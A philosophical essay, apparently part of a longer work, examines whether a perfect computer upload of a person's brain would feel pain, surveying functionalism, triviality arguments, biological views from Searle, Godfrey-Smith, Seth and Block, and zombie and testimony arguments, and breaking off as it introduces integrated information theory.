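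The contributor suspected that people believe in conscious simulations because they imagine glowing neurons on a screen, triggering each other. The machine actually contains a long series of logical operations that look nothing like a brain. These operations relate to Simone only because somebody interprets them that way, and under another interpretation they might be a weather forecast. If Simone used sign language, her shadow could also claim to be conscious, but nobody would believe it.

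In a later note, the contributor admitted that this might be only an argument from incredulity, and that they had rejected what functionalism implies because it seemed too strange. That criticism seems right for the pencil marks. People are poor judges of what a process lasting millions of years could amount to, and someone who had only seen brain cells exchanging chemicals would not expect a brain to have a mind either.

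A better objection is that marks on paper do not act on each other. In Helen's brain, one neuron affects the next, but on paper the number for one neuron affects the number for another only when somebody reads it, does a sum and writes down the result. An ordinary computer works similarly, since numbers sit in memory until a processor fetches them. In both cases the second number still depends on the first, because changing the first would have changed the second. If this dependence is enough for a brain's organisation, a functionalist has to accept that the paper and the person writing on it together have Simone's organisation. If a functionalist instead requires the parts to act on each other directly, the paper fails, but an upload on an ordinary computer might fail too, as supporters of integrated information theory believe for other reasons.

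### A nation of neurons

In the example of China's population organised like a brain, which Ned Block made famous in 1978, the parts do act on each other. Each inhabitant plays the role of a neuron. When she gets the right calls, she calls the people on her list, and the network controls an artificial body, all by radio. (The Russian physicist and writer Anatoly Dneprov had used a similar idea in a 1961 short story.) China has about 1.4 billion people and a brain has 86 billion neurons, so each person would have to stand in for about sixty neurons. Block thought it clear that this nation would not have experiences of its own, however well its artificial body behaved, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it would have a mind.

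Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, used a similar arrangement against the Chinese room. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, they compared Searle's man to the single processor of an old-fashioned computer and suggested making him one of a great many people working at the same time. He would then do only a tiny part of the job, so it would not be surprising if he didn't understand the conversation. Searle answered with a gymnasium full of English speakers, each following a few rules. He thought it obvious that neither the individuals nor the group would understand Chinese.

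Nobody disputes that the individuals don't understand Chinese, since no single neuron does either. Searle's claim about the group rests on intuition, which may be unreliable here because it is hard to think of a crowd as one thing when each member already has a mind. If radios did the people's jobs automatically, the nation would be an unusually large computer, and the idea that it had a mind would seem less absurd. Still, functionalists have to accept that if an upload is in pain because it has Helen's organisation, a nation with that organisation would be in pain too.

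### Can a rock run Helen's brain?

So far both sides have agreed about which program a system is running. Hilary Putnam, who had helped invent functionalism, came to doubt that there is a fact about this. In 1988 he offered a proof that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Searle claimed that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, and running the right program is enough for a mind, then a rock has Helen's mind and everyone else's. Philosophers call this the *triviality problem*.

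Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof using a program with two states, A and B, that alternate. A lamp that blinks on and off once a minute runs this program. A rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07 is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. The range of states it passes through in the first minute is r₁, the range in the second is r₂, and so on.

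| Minute from | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | on | off | on | off | on | off | on |
| Rock | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | r₄ | r₅ | r₆ | r₇ |
| Program | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Putnam defines the rock's state A as "r₁ or r₃ or r₅ or r₇" and its state B as "r₂ or r₄ or r₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the lamp does. The same method works for longer programs. Someone with a record of every state of Helen's upload while it gave one answer could match those states with successive states of the rock.

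Chalmers replies that running a program takes more than going through the right states once. Whenever the system is in state A, it must be true that it *would* go on to B, however it got to A. The rule must also hold for states that don't come up on a particular run. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that isn't on Putnam's list, whereas the lamp would have kept blinking. Conditions about what would have happened in other circumstances are called *counterfactual*.

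For an upload, the important counterfactuals are about its inputs. Suppose the lamp has a button instead of a timer, and switches between on and off only when somebody presses it. If somebody presses the button at the start of every minute, the lamp produces the sequence in the table, and Putnam can match it with the rock as before. But if nobody had pressed the button at 12:03, the lamp would have stayed on, while the rock would still have moved on to r₄, which Putnam counts as "off". In the same way, if the nurse had asked Helen's upload about her ankle instead of her wrist, its later states would have been different, but the rock's would not, because the rock only matches a record of what the upload actually did.

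Chalmers then found that Putnam's argument was harder to defeat than this suggests. Suppose an object records all its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. If its outputs are right for every input, its states can be matched with *any* program that has those inputs and outputs, and all the counterfactuals hold. For example, such a machine that only prints zeros would count as running a program that checks whether numbers are prime and then prints zero whatever it finds. Functionalism would then be almost the same as behaviourism, since any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

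Chalmers's solution is to require that states have parts. Each part of the program's state must correspond to a separate region of the machine, and the regions must affect each other as the program specifies. The machine that prints zeros has no regions that interact like the parts of a prime-checking program. This is why his description of a brain has many components. The requirement is strict because every possible state must lead to the right next state. A program whose state has 1,000 parts, with ten possible values each, has 10^1000 possible states, and Chalmers estimates that an arbitrary set of physical states has less than one chance in (10^1000)^(10^1000) of satisfying the requirement.

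An ordinary computer running Helen's upload seems to pass. It stores a number for each neuron in a separate part of memory, and if a technician changed one of them, the numbers for connected neurons would change accordingly. But computers move data around, so the condition about regions would have to allow a neuron's number to change location. Philosophers also haven't agreed on how much freedom to allow when matching a program to a machine. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a recent result by Sutter and colleagues that amounts to an even stronger triviality argument, in which interventions on the machine have all the effects expected from the program. Chalmers's answer therefore depends on ruling out contrived ways of dividing a machine into parts, as well as on counterfactuals.

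### What happened and what could have happened

The appeal to counterfactuals creates its own problem. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that whether a system is computing depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, whereas what someone feels now seems to depend only on what is happening now. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a limited period any object goes through the same states as a given program running on a given input. He concludes that function can never explain feelings.

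Suppose engineers run Helen's upload for one minute and record every change in every simulated neuron. They then build a second machine whose simulated neurons replay the recording without affecting each other. Both machines go through the same states, but only the first would have responded to a different question. If only the first is in pain, pain seems to depend on how a machine would have responded to questions that nobody asked. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this difficulty clearer by considering a part of a system that happens to be idle. Disconnecting that part without disturbing anything else would change how the system would have responded to some other inputs, but it is hard to believe that it would change the system's experience.

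A functionalist can answer that the recording also differs from the upload in what actually happens. In the upload, one neuron's firing makes the next one fire. In the second machine, the recording makes both fire, and neither affects the other. This difference explains why a replay might feel nothing, and the explanation doesn't depend on questions the nurse never asked. It does not fully answer Maudlin, because an idle part doesn't cause anything. Perhaps a functionalist should say that experience depends on the causes at work at the time, and that counterfactuals are mainly a way to find out what those causes are.

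### Does a computation need an interpreter?

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might rule out saying that a wall runs WordStar. But he thought a deeper problem was that nothing is a computation unless somebody treats it as one. A natural object might be shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used it as one. Similarly, physicists find voltages inside a computer, and people decide which voltages count as ones and which as zeros.

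Lerchner builds on this idea. He argues that because voltages vary continuously, someone has to sort them into a limited set of symbols, an "alphabet", before there is any computation. He calls whoever does the sorting a *mapmaker* and argues that a mapmaker must already be conscious. If so, computation presupposes consciousness and cannot produce it. He asks us to imagine a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on how the voltages are matched to symbols, the series can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages makes one reading correct. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends his view that computation is a way people describe nature, not something that happens in it.

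What a logic gate computes can depend on how we interpret its signals. For example, a gate's output might be high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means 1, the gate computes AND, since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If "high" means 0, the same gate computes OR, since it gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai accept that such labels depend on an observer and that consciousness cannot depend on the labels. But they argue that a circuit's causal organisation does not depend on them. Whether a voltage opens the next gate depends on the device, not on what anyone calls the voltage. They compare this to drawing a triangle on a graph and swapping the axes, which changes the coordinates but not the angles. If engineers swapped the names "0" and "1" throughout Helen's upload, every event in the machine would still have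 the same causes and effects. As for the melody, they agree that a single series of voltages can be read in many ways, but a working machine also responds in a definite way when somebody changes its inputs or parts, which rules out many of those readings.

Lerchner's point about sorting is harder to answer than his point about names. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but the program treats the two voltages as the same symbol. Ma and Kanai reply that scientists can test such groupings. If the next gate responds the same way to both voltages, the device itself treats them alike, and if it doesn't, the grouping is wrong. This seems right, but more than one grouping may pass the test. The same machine has one organisation at the level of transistors and another at the level of simulated neurons, and the test doesn't determine which, if either, matters to experience. Ma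 and Kanai leave that question to theories of consciousness.

Searle grants that scientists might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a text editor running on his computer. He denies only that the pattern would be a computation before somebody interpreted it as one. But a functionalist about pain needs only the pattern. She can say that Helen's upload is in pain because its parts affect each other as the parts of Helen's brain do, whether or not that counts as computation.

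Lerchner also argues that pain never causes anything that happens in a computer. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, and it would switch the same way whatever the computer's symbols meant. But Helen's neurons also fire when a voltage crosses a threshold, and her pain is still real. Lerchner answers that her pain is part of the physical activity of a living body, so it can help cause what she says. A functionalist could likewise say that the upload's pain is part of the physical activity in its chips, unless pain requires some feature that living tissue has and chips lack.

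## Can a physicalist hold that the material matters?

Several philosophers and neuroscientists have tried to identify a feature of living tissue that chips might lack. If the feature is physical, thinking that Helen's upload lacks it does not make them dualists. But Hanson's eight protons are physical too, so a serious proposal also needs a reason to think the feature matters to minds. Its supporters should be willing to accept a mind made of another material with the same feature. If they aren't, they seem to favour the material for its own sake.

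### Pain as a process in neurons

Mind-brain identity theorists have the simplest proposal. Helen's pain is a certain kind of activity in neurons, and her upload has no neurons. They compare this with discoveries in physics and chemistry. As the philosopher Thomas Nagel explained in 1993 in The New York Review of Books, scientists who found that water is H₂O, or that light is electromagnetic radiation, learned what these things are and not just what causes them. J. J. C. Smart thought that simplicity favoured treating pain the same way, because if pain merely accompanied brain activity, an extra law of nature would have to connect the two.

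Hilary Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes and rivers contain a clear liquid that quenches thirst, as water does, but has a different chemical composition. Many philosophers agree that this liquid isn't water. Their reason is that it isn't H₂O, not that it lacks some non-physical wateriness. An identity theorist can similarly say that the upload has a state that does everything pain does but isn't pain.

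The comparison with water answers the charge of dualism, but it doesn't show that the upload feels nothing. Not every word names a single substance, as "water" does. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and people can make a clock out of almost anything. To show that pain is more like water than like jade, identity theorists can point out that drugs and injuries that change the activity of neurons also change what people feel. But they also change the brain's organisation. An anaesthetic that keeps Helen's neurons from signalling normally disrupts that organisation too, so functionalists also expect her to lose consciousness.

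Pain also differs from water and heat. Nagel notes that scientists could explain heat as the motion of molecules only because they had set aside how heat feels, but they cannot set aside how pain feels when explaining pain. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that a liquid could seem exactly like water without being water, but anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. If the upload has a state that feels just like Helen's pain, then it is in pain, whatever its material. An identity theorist must therefore claim that the upload has no such feeling, and the liquid on Putnam's planet gives no reason to believe that.

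A strict identity theorist rules out pain in anything without neurons. David Armstrong and David Lewis later defended a looser version, on which pain is whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically leads to wincing and complaints. In people that state is brain activity, but in an upload it could be activity in chips. Somebody can therefore say that Helen's pain is a brain state and still accept that an upload could feel pain. Pelczar places Armstrong and Lewis closer to behaviourism than most functionalists are.

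### Milk, sugar and minds

Searle held that the mind is a physical feature of the brain that causes it, a view he called *biological naturalism*. In his 1980 paper, he expected the mind to depend on the brain's biochemistry as much as lactation and photosynthesis depend on theirs. On his view, Helen's upload lacks the brain's "causal powers", the physical capacity of brain tissue to produce mental states.

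Searle accepted that Martians might have minds even if their brains were made of different stuff from ours. He treated this as an empirical question, like whether something with a chemistry unlike that of chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. Critics at Berkeley suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal processes the mind requires. Searle had no objection, because such a device would not owe its mind to its program alone.

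Searle gave much less reason to think that the chemistry matters. Even if his Chinese room shows that a program isn't enough for understanding, it doesn't show what else understanding requires. According to Fandom's psychology wiki, the philosopher Jerry Fodor complained that Searle never explains why a mind needs biochemistry like the brain's. Fodor found it more plausible that a thought is about a desk because of how the thinker is connected to the desk. An upload with a robot body could have such a connection, though this would not settle whether the upload felt pain.

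Searle could reply that people often know something has a power before they know how it works. Doctors knew that willow bark relieved pain long before chemists isolated the compound responsible. But doctors could also try other barks and see that they didn't help, whereas nobody has been able to compare a brain with an upload. Searle also says that we credit dogs and apes with minds partly because their eyes and skin are made of stuff like ours. That gives us more evidence of a mind in a dog than in a machine that behaves equally well, but it doesn't give us evidence that the machine lacks one.

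### Is Searle a property dualist?

Some philosophers doubt that Searle was a physicalist. He held that consciousness exists only from a first-person point of view, and that one could not say what an experience is by describing the brain from the outside. Yet he insisted that consciousness is a physical property of the brain. In *The New York Review of Books*, Nagel agrees about the first-person point of view but asks what it could mean to call such a property physical, since he thinks physical things by definition exist independently of any point of view. He concludes that Searle was making "an essentially dualistic claim" in language that expressed a dislike of dualism. Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, also argues that Searle's view hardly differs from a kind of property dualism on which experiences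 have no effects.

Searle always denied being a dualist. In a passage that Nagel quotes, Searle rejects substance dualism, property dualism and materialism because he thinks they share an outdated assumption that nothing mental can be physical. In *Why I Am Not a Property Dualist* (2002), he concedes that his view looks like property dualism to many people, but he answers that neurons cause consciousness in the way that molecules cause solidity, which makes consciousness an ordinary part of nature.

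Nagel had already criticised that kind of comparison. Once we know how the molecules in water roll around each other, we can see why water is liquid, but knowing what neurons do doesn't let us see why pain hurts. Searle attributed this difference to the limits of our imagination. We picture both the molecules and the liquid from the outside, he said, but we have to imagine pain from the inside. Nagel agreed, and inferred that nobody really understands yet what it means to say that mental states are states of the brain.

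Much of the dispute over whether Searle was a property dualist is about the word "physical". If it covers only what can in principle be fully described from the outside, he was one. If it covers every feature a brain has because of what its neurons do, he wasn't, but neither are many people who call themselves property dualists. Whether he was one makes no difference to the charge of implicit dualism. Searle rejected uploads because he thought chips lack the brain's power to produce experiences, and he could have given the same reason whether or not experiences were physical.

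### Storms in cells and waves in brains

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, is more specific than Searle about which physical features might matter. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he begins with metabolism, the chemistry by which a cell uses energy to maintain itself. It takes place in water, at a scale of millionths of a millimetre, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The working parts of a cell are too weak to resist these collisions, so they work by nudging the resulting random movements in useful directions. Engineers, by contrast, design computer chips to keep random movements from affecting the result.

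Godfrey-Smith uses this picture to argue against dualism. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until he could walk into it as into a mill. He wrote that he would find only parts pushing each other, and nothing to explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith answers that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill, and that large machines are a poor guide to what living matter can do. He emphasises the material because he wants to explain how a purely physical creature could have experiences.

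As evidence that metabolism matters, Godfrey-Smith points out that every uncontroversial example of a mind is alive, and that even bacteria sense their surroundings and respond in ways that keep them alive. This may explain where minds came from, but it doesn't show that they couldn't arise in some other way. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith fails to make sense of any of the steps from chemistry to life, from life to simple cognition, and from there to experience.

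Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, suggests that experience depends on a combination of two kinds of activity in nervous systems. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons across synapses, and electrical rhythms occur across large parts of the brain. An upload on ordinary chips would calculate these rhythms, but nothing in the chips would oscillate as the brain does.

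Godfrey-Smith relies partly on experiments with fruit flies. In one, researchers moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles a second in its brain. The rhythm changed when they rewarded the fly and was much weaker when the fly was in a sleep-like state. In a later experiment, flies saw a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and their brain activity mostly matched the large one's flicker. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains, so that the flies associated the small object with reward. The flies then paid more attention to the small object, and their brains' own faster rhythm synchronized with its flicker.

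He thinks such rhythms could also explain why an experience seems like a single whole. Sights, bodily sensations and mood would all contribute to the same large-scale pattern, so a person's tiredness could affect everything else she felt.

The experiments connect the rhythms with attention in flies, whose brains are built very differently from ours. They don't show that flies experience anything, or that the electrical waves themselves matter. The waves may be a by-product of neurons firing in sync. If only the timing matters, an upload could reproduce it.

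Godfrey-Smith thinks a conscious machine might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as us, but would need hardware unlike that of today's computers. *Minds, machines, and molecules* argues that some existing machines already meet the conditions he set in his work on metabolism. These include Brownian computers, which use the random motion of molecules to compute. Meeting those conditions could make them candidates for having feelings.

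Godfrey-Smith also doubts that an upload could behave exactly like Helen. He thinks a perfect functional duplicate is impossible because similarity of function is a matter of degree. For example, a chip might respond a millisecond later than the neuron it replaced. Chalmers replied that neurons are noisy, so a duplicate only has to stay within the range in which the brain itself varies. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons also change whenever they operate, and that small differences would accumulate. This casts doubt on whether anybody could build an ideal upload, but it is no reason to think that an ideal upload would feel nothing.

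In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel reads Godfrey-Smith as holding that computers lack some ability that consciousness requires. To defend that position, Schwitzgebel says, one has to show that consciousness requires the ability and that computers can't have it. Most of the abilities scientists have proposed, such as monitoring one's own states or combining a lot of information, look like things computers could do.

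### Being alive

Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, describes Seth as a leading materialist, and Seth connects consciousness with life. Living cells constantly rebuild their own parts, including the boundary between them and their surroundings. Biologists call this *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A car factory produces cars, not itself, and the computer running Helen's upload doesn't rebuild itself either.

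Seth arrives at self-production by starting from ordinary perception:

1. The brain constantly predicts the signals that reach it and corrects its predictions when they turn out wrong. What a person perceives is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals.
2. Some predictions concern the body, such as its blood pressure. Their main purpose is to keep the body in a state in which it can survive. Seth thinks that this explains why emotions and moods feel good or bad.
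3. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds, in which case a neuron's signalling is not separate from its upkeep.
4. Experience may therefore depend on self-maintenance all the way down to single cells.

Seth uses the *free energy principle* to connect the brain's predictions with the upkeep of cells. According to this mathematical theory, living things resist decay by keeping a quantity called free energy low, which under certain assumptions amounts to reducing errors in prediction. The theory would apply to a single cell as well as to a brain. Seth acknowledges that scientists still dispute its larger claims.

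The point about emotions gives Seth an advantage over Searle because it connects a biological need with what some experiences are like. The step to single cells is weaker. Even if feelings evolved to regulate a living body, something without one might still have them. Similarly, writing probably began as a way to keep accounts, but people also use it for poetry.

Seth could reply that the brain still depends on its cells' upkeep from moment to moment. But neurons take hours or days to replace most of their proteins, and Helen's pain starts within a fraction of a second. If her neurons paused their repairs for a second but kept signalling normally, it would be odd for her pain to stop. Neurons need energy more urgently than repairs, and people faint within seconds when blood stops reaching the brain. But their neurons also stop signalling normally, so fainting doesn't show whether energy matters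 in itself or only because signalling requires it.

Seth also argues that his view is no more speculative than its main rival, because every conscious system we know of is alive. But every one of them also evolved on Earth, and hardly anybody thinks consciousness requires that. The fact that all known conscious systems share a feature is weak evidence that consciousness requires it, unless there is a separate reason to think the feature is relevant.

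He takes one possible reason from the biochemist Nick Lane, who studies mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Lane suggests that mitochondria produce strong electrical fields that may affect how neurons fire, and that anaesthetics work by disrupting the processes behind these fields. Experiments could test this. But if the fields matter only because they affect firing, an upload that reproduced their effects would lose nothing relevant.

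Seth rejects the idea of a mysterious life force and the view that only carbon-based life can be conscious. He thinks a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, but it might be made of something quite different from us. He also thinks some living things may not be conscious, and he leaves open what else consciousness requires. He admits his case may be "wrong altogether".

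### Electricity and chemistry

Block made a narrower proposal in his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* He distinguishes *roles*, which are patterns of causes and effects, from *realisers*, which are the physical mechanisms that carry them out. In a January 2026 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he gave the example of adding numbers, which gears, relays and electronic circuits can all do. People who expect computers to become conscious usually assume that only roles matter to consciousness, but Block thinks realisers may matter too. One might object that realisers are themselves carrying out smaller computations. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a summary of the paper, Block answers that anyone who looks at smaller and smaller parts will eventually reach something that isn't computation.

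Block's main candidate is the way brains combine electricity and chemistry. A signal travels along a neuron electrically, usually crosses to the next neuron as a chemical and then becomes electrical again. The upload's chips represent the chemicals but don't release any. Block cites comb jellies, an ancient group of sea animals, as a hint that the combination matters. At one stage of their lives, their nervous systems work almost entirely by electricity. Block told Carroll that this design did not lead to more complex animals, whereas the combination did.

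To explain the difference, Godfrey-Smith suggests that a purely electrical system might be very fast but hard for experience to rewire, whereas chemical synapses are easier to modify. If so, chemistry helped complex animals evolve by letting them learn. An ideal upload learns just as Helen does, so it has that benefit without the chemistry. The comb jellies therefore give no reason to think that chemistry also determines whether something feels.

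Block calls the idea "just a speculation". He says we can judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious only by extrapolating from ourselves. We could go by the computations in our brains or by the mechanisms underneath them, and he gives each option a probability of 50%. He is a physicalist and thinks dualism adds a mystery without explaining consciousness. He also doesn't think the material itself matters. Neurons that used different ions, or perhaps even silicon, might do just as well if they worked by similar mechanisms.

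Pelczar contrasts Block with Cao. Block holds that biology could matter to consciousness even if a machine could do everything neurons do. He therefore questions the bridging premise itself, not just whether an ideal upload is possible.

### Is this just prejudice?

A weaker charge than dualism is *substrate chauvinism*, an arbitrary prejudice in favour of the material we are made of. Hanson's joke about protons is a version of this charge.

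Searle, Godfrey-Smith, Seth and Block doubt that the upload would feel anything, so they could all agree that beings alike in both function and experience deserve the same treatment. The charge of implicit dualism would be fair if they accepted that the upload's pain felt just like Helen's but thought it didn't count because a machine was having it.

They could still be prejudiced about which systems have feelings. One way to check is to ask whether they would consider a strange material conscious if it had the feature they think is important. All four would, or would at least allow that it might be. A strict identity theorist who insisted on neurons, whatever another material could do, would be more open to the charge.

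Schwitzgebel mentions the possibility that consciousness requires a great many processes to run at the same time, and that a fast processor working through them one by one would not be enough, even if it got the same results. Somebody who believed this would accept an upload on a silicon machine that ran the processes together and reject the same upload on one that ran them in sequence.

A critic might suspect that people choose these features *because* computers lack them. It is easy to find something that all brains share and no computer has, and the proposals range from self-production to electrical rhythms and chemical signals. The variety suggests that the evidence does not yet favour any one of them. But functionalists also disagree about which level of organisation matters, and they could equally be suspected of choosing organisation because computers can copy it. A hypothesis with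 little support becomes a prejudice only if its supporters refuse to give it up when the evidence goes against it. On present evidence, Block's even odds are easier to defend than a confident claim that the upload feels nothing.

### Four combinations

Rejecting uploads does not make somebody a dualist, and being a dualist does not commit anybody to rejecting them. All four combinations have defenders:

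| | Thinks an ideal upload would have a mind | Denies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Physicalist** | Hanson | Strict identity theorists; Searle, by his own account |
| **Dualist** | Chalmers | Caplan |

If Nagel is right about Searle, Searle belongs in the bottom row with Caplan, but strict identity theorists would stay where they are. Block is a physicalist who fits neither column because he hasn't made up his mind.

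People could hold an inconsistent combination without noticing. But the columns differ in a belief about which physical systems have minds, and neither physicalism nor dualism implies such a belief by itself.

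## Could there be a difference in consciousness that behaviour never shows?

Someone can doubt that Helen's upload feels pain without believing in anything non-physical. But if the upload does lack something, the lack never changes what it says or does, so the missing ingredient can seem to do as little as a soul would. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) finds believing in zombies exactly as silly as believing in gremlins that have no effects.

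### Why an unconscious upload is not a zombie

Philosophers have for decades discussed zombies, atom-for-atom copies of conscious people that feel nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, G. F. Stout described a whole world of such beings to attack philosophers whose views seemed to allow one, an idea he found incredible. In 1970 Keith Campbell imagined an "imitation man" whose brain states matched ours physically and chemically but who felt no pain and saw no colours. A few years later Robert Kirk used zombies to argue against physicalism in general.

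If Helen's upload felt nothing, it would be a functional zombie rather than a zombie in this sense, because it has chips in place of neurons. Physicalists can accept that functional zombies are possible.

One argument against zombies may still count against unconscious uploads, because it depends on what zombies say, not what they are made of.

### What makes one report true and the other false?

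If somebody asked Helen whether she was conscious, she would say yes, and so would her upload. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, recounts that Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made this point in 1991. Minsky argued that a simulation that worked just like a brain would claim to be conscious, and he asked why anyone should think it was lying.

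An upload without feelings could say it had them and be mistaken rather than lying. Liars know the truth, but the upload would be as sincere as Helen, in whatever sense it could be sincere. The *argument from testimony* is that this mistake needs explaining. Every state that leads Helen to her answer has a counterpart that leads the upload to the same answer, so it is hard to see why her report would be true and the upload's false.

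In *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky observes that when people attend to their own awareness, they can think something like "I am aware" and then say it aloud. Their awareness seems to have moved their lips. *Epiphenomenalism* is the view that experiences have no physical effects. It is a natural view for anyone who thinks that zombies are possible, because a zombie's lips move just as its conscious twin's do, so the twin's experiences seem to play no part in moving them.

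Chalmers accepts something close to this. In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, he imagines a zombie twin who writes whole chapters about consciousness though he is not conscious. Something physical must explain why the twin writes them. The same explanation applies to Chalmers, so it does not depend on his being conscious. Chalmers finds this disturbing but not obviously fatal to his view. Yudkowsky compares the view to believing that fire releases a substance called phlogiston that has no effects, so something else must explain why fire melts snow. He has more sympathy for Descartes, because a soul that moved the body would at least explain why people talk about it.

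Dennett calls a zombie that can reflect on its own states a *zimbo*. Any zombie that behaves like us must be one, because a judge could keep asking it what it was like to answer the previous question. Zimboes would think they were in pain and wonder why pain has to hurt. They would be wrong, but nobody, including them, could ever discover it. Dennett concludes that there is no real difference between zimboes and us. He compares consciousness to health. Nobody could take away an athlete's health and leave every organ working perfectly, because health is not something the body has in addition to working properly.

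Functionalists and their critics disagree about whether consciousness is a matter of things working properly. Health is also an awkward example for defenders of uploads, because a robot in perfect working order isn't alive and so is healthy only in a loose sense.

In *Part IV. CONSCIOUSNESS*, a draft book chapter, Minsky (2005) suggests how people come to talk about consciousness. Most of what a brain does goes unnoticed, but an obstacle can start processes that use recent memories, work one step at a time, describe things in symbols or words, and draw on the person's models of herself. If another part of the brain detected when all these processes were running together, people might imagine it was detecting a single thing and call that thing "awareness" or "me". Minsky thinks machines with the same parts might also learn to talk about their "mental experiences".

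*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* argues that even beings without experience would talk this way. A zombie that looked at a rose could draw it, so it must have access to a detailed picture, not just the words "red rose". It could also recognise the colours within a tenth of a second, which would be too fast if it had to decode them from a grid of numbers. If somebody asked how it knew the rose was red, it might say that each part of the picture simply struck it as the right colour, which is much like what people say about the redness of red.

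Explanations like these both support and weaken the argument from testimony. If the brain's organisation explains why people claim to be conscious, the upload makes the same claim for the same reason. But the explanation doesn't refer to experience, so unless experience *is* that organisation, a being could make the claim without having any experience.

### A switch across the room

*The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* extends Yudkowsky's argument to beings that are not physically identical. Suppose somebody across the room tells you that flipping a switch will end your consciousness without affecting your brain. You would expect to go on talking about consciousness for the same reasons as before, so you have no reason to believe the claim. Yet the switch does affect your brain slightly. If it weighs one gram and is ten metres away, its gravity accelerates every particle in your head by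 about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared. Heat jostles the particles far more than that, but the effect isn't zero, so the principle has to cover cases where something physical changes. Yudkowsky proposes that anything that ended your consciousness should also stop you talking about it, since your consciousness is one of the causes of the talk.

He then imagines a debate in which Albert proposes to replace a person's neurons with tiny robots that do the same job, each taking over between one spike and the next. Bernice protests that this would kill the person and leave the robots to make the body talk. Albert accuses her of believing in facts about consciousness that have no effects. She denies it: "I can experimentally detect the difference between neurons and robots."

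Yudkowsky thinks the principle supports Albert, but he leaves his reasons for later essays. Bernice has the stronger argument here. Flipping the switch leaves the causes of a person's talk in place, whereas Albert's operation replaces them with robots. Unless a robot that does a neuron's job counts as the same cause, the principle doesn't show that the person stays conscious. A functionalist would say the robot does count, but Bernice is not a functionalist, and the switch gives her no reason to become one.

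### Two kettles

A physicalist can take Bernice's answer further. An old kettle whistles because steam rushes through its spout. Somebody could build an electric kettle that measures the temperature and plays a recording of the whistle when the water boils, but steam would still cause the old kettle's whistle. In the same way, an identity theorist can say that Helen's pain is a state of her neurons and that this state makes her say "yes", while in the upload a state of the chips does the same job but isn't pain. On this view Helen's pain has effects, unlike Dennett's gremlins.

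But somebody in the next room could not tell from the whistle which kettle was boiling. Helen, too, would have said "yes" if she had had chips instead of neurons. What she says therefore can't show whether neurons are necessary. Probability theory makes the problem precise. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how likely each of them makes it:

odds after hearing "yes" = odds before × P("yes" if it feels pain) ÷ P("yes" if it feels nothing)

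If we already know that the upload is a faithful copy of Helen, it is equally likely to give this answer whether or not it is conscious, because its organisation determines the answer. Someone who began with even odds, as Block does, should still have even odds afterwards. The answer would matter more if we weren't sure the copy was faithful, because it would then be evidence about the upload's organisation.

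Helen has the pain, so a physicalist can reply that the pain itself is part of her evidence for it. The upload would lack that evidence without realising it. Similarly, people who are awake normally know that they are, although dreamers can be just as sure of it. This reply explains how Helen could know about her own pain even if the upload is mistaken about having any. But suppose somebody tells Helen that surgeons replaced her neurons with chips last night. An identity theorist would have to tell her that, if this is true, she has felt nothing all morning. She would be equally unconvinced whether the identity theorist was right or wrong.

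### Integrated information

One scientific theory of consciousness allows exactly this kind of hidden difference. *Integrated information theory*, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect each other, whatever the system does for the outside world. Its supporters begin with features that they find in every experience. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* lists five: an experience exists for its subject alone, has distinct components, differs from every other experience, is unified, and has definite limits. They then look for physical systems whose causes and effects have matching features, roughly as follows:

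1. Choose a set of physical units, such as neurons or transistors. Work out how their present state affects what they do next and what it implies about what they did before.
2. Imagine cutting some of the connections, so that one group of units no longer influences another.
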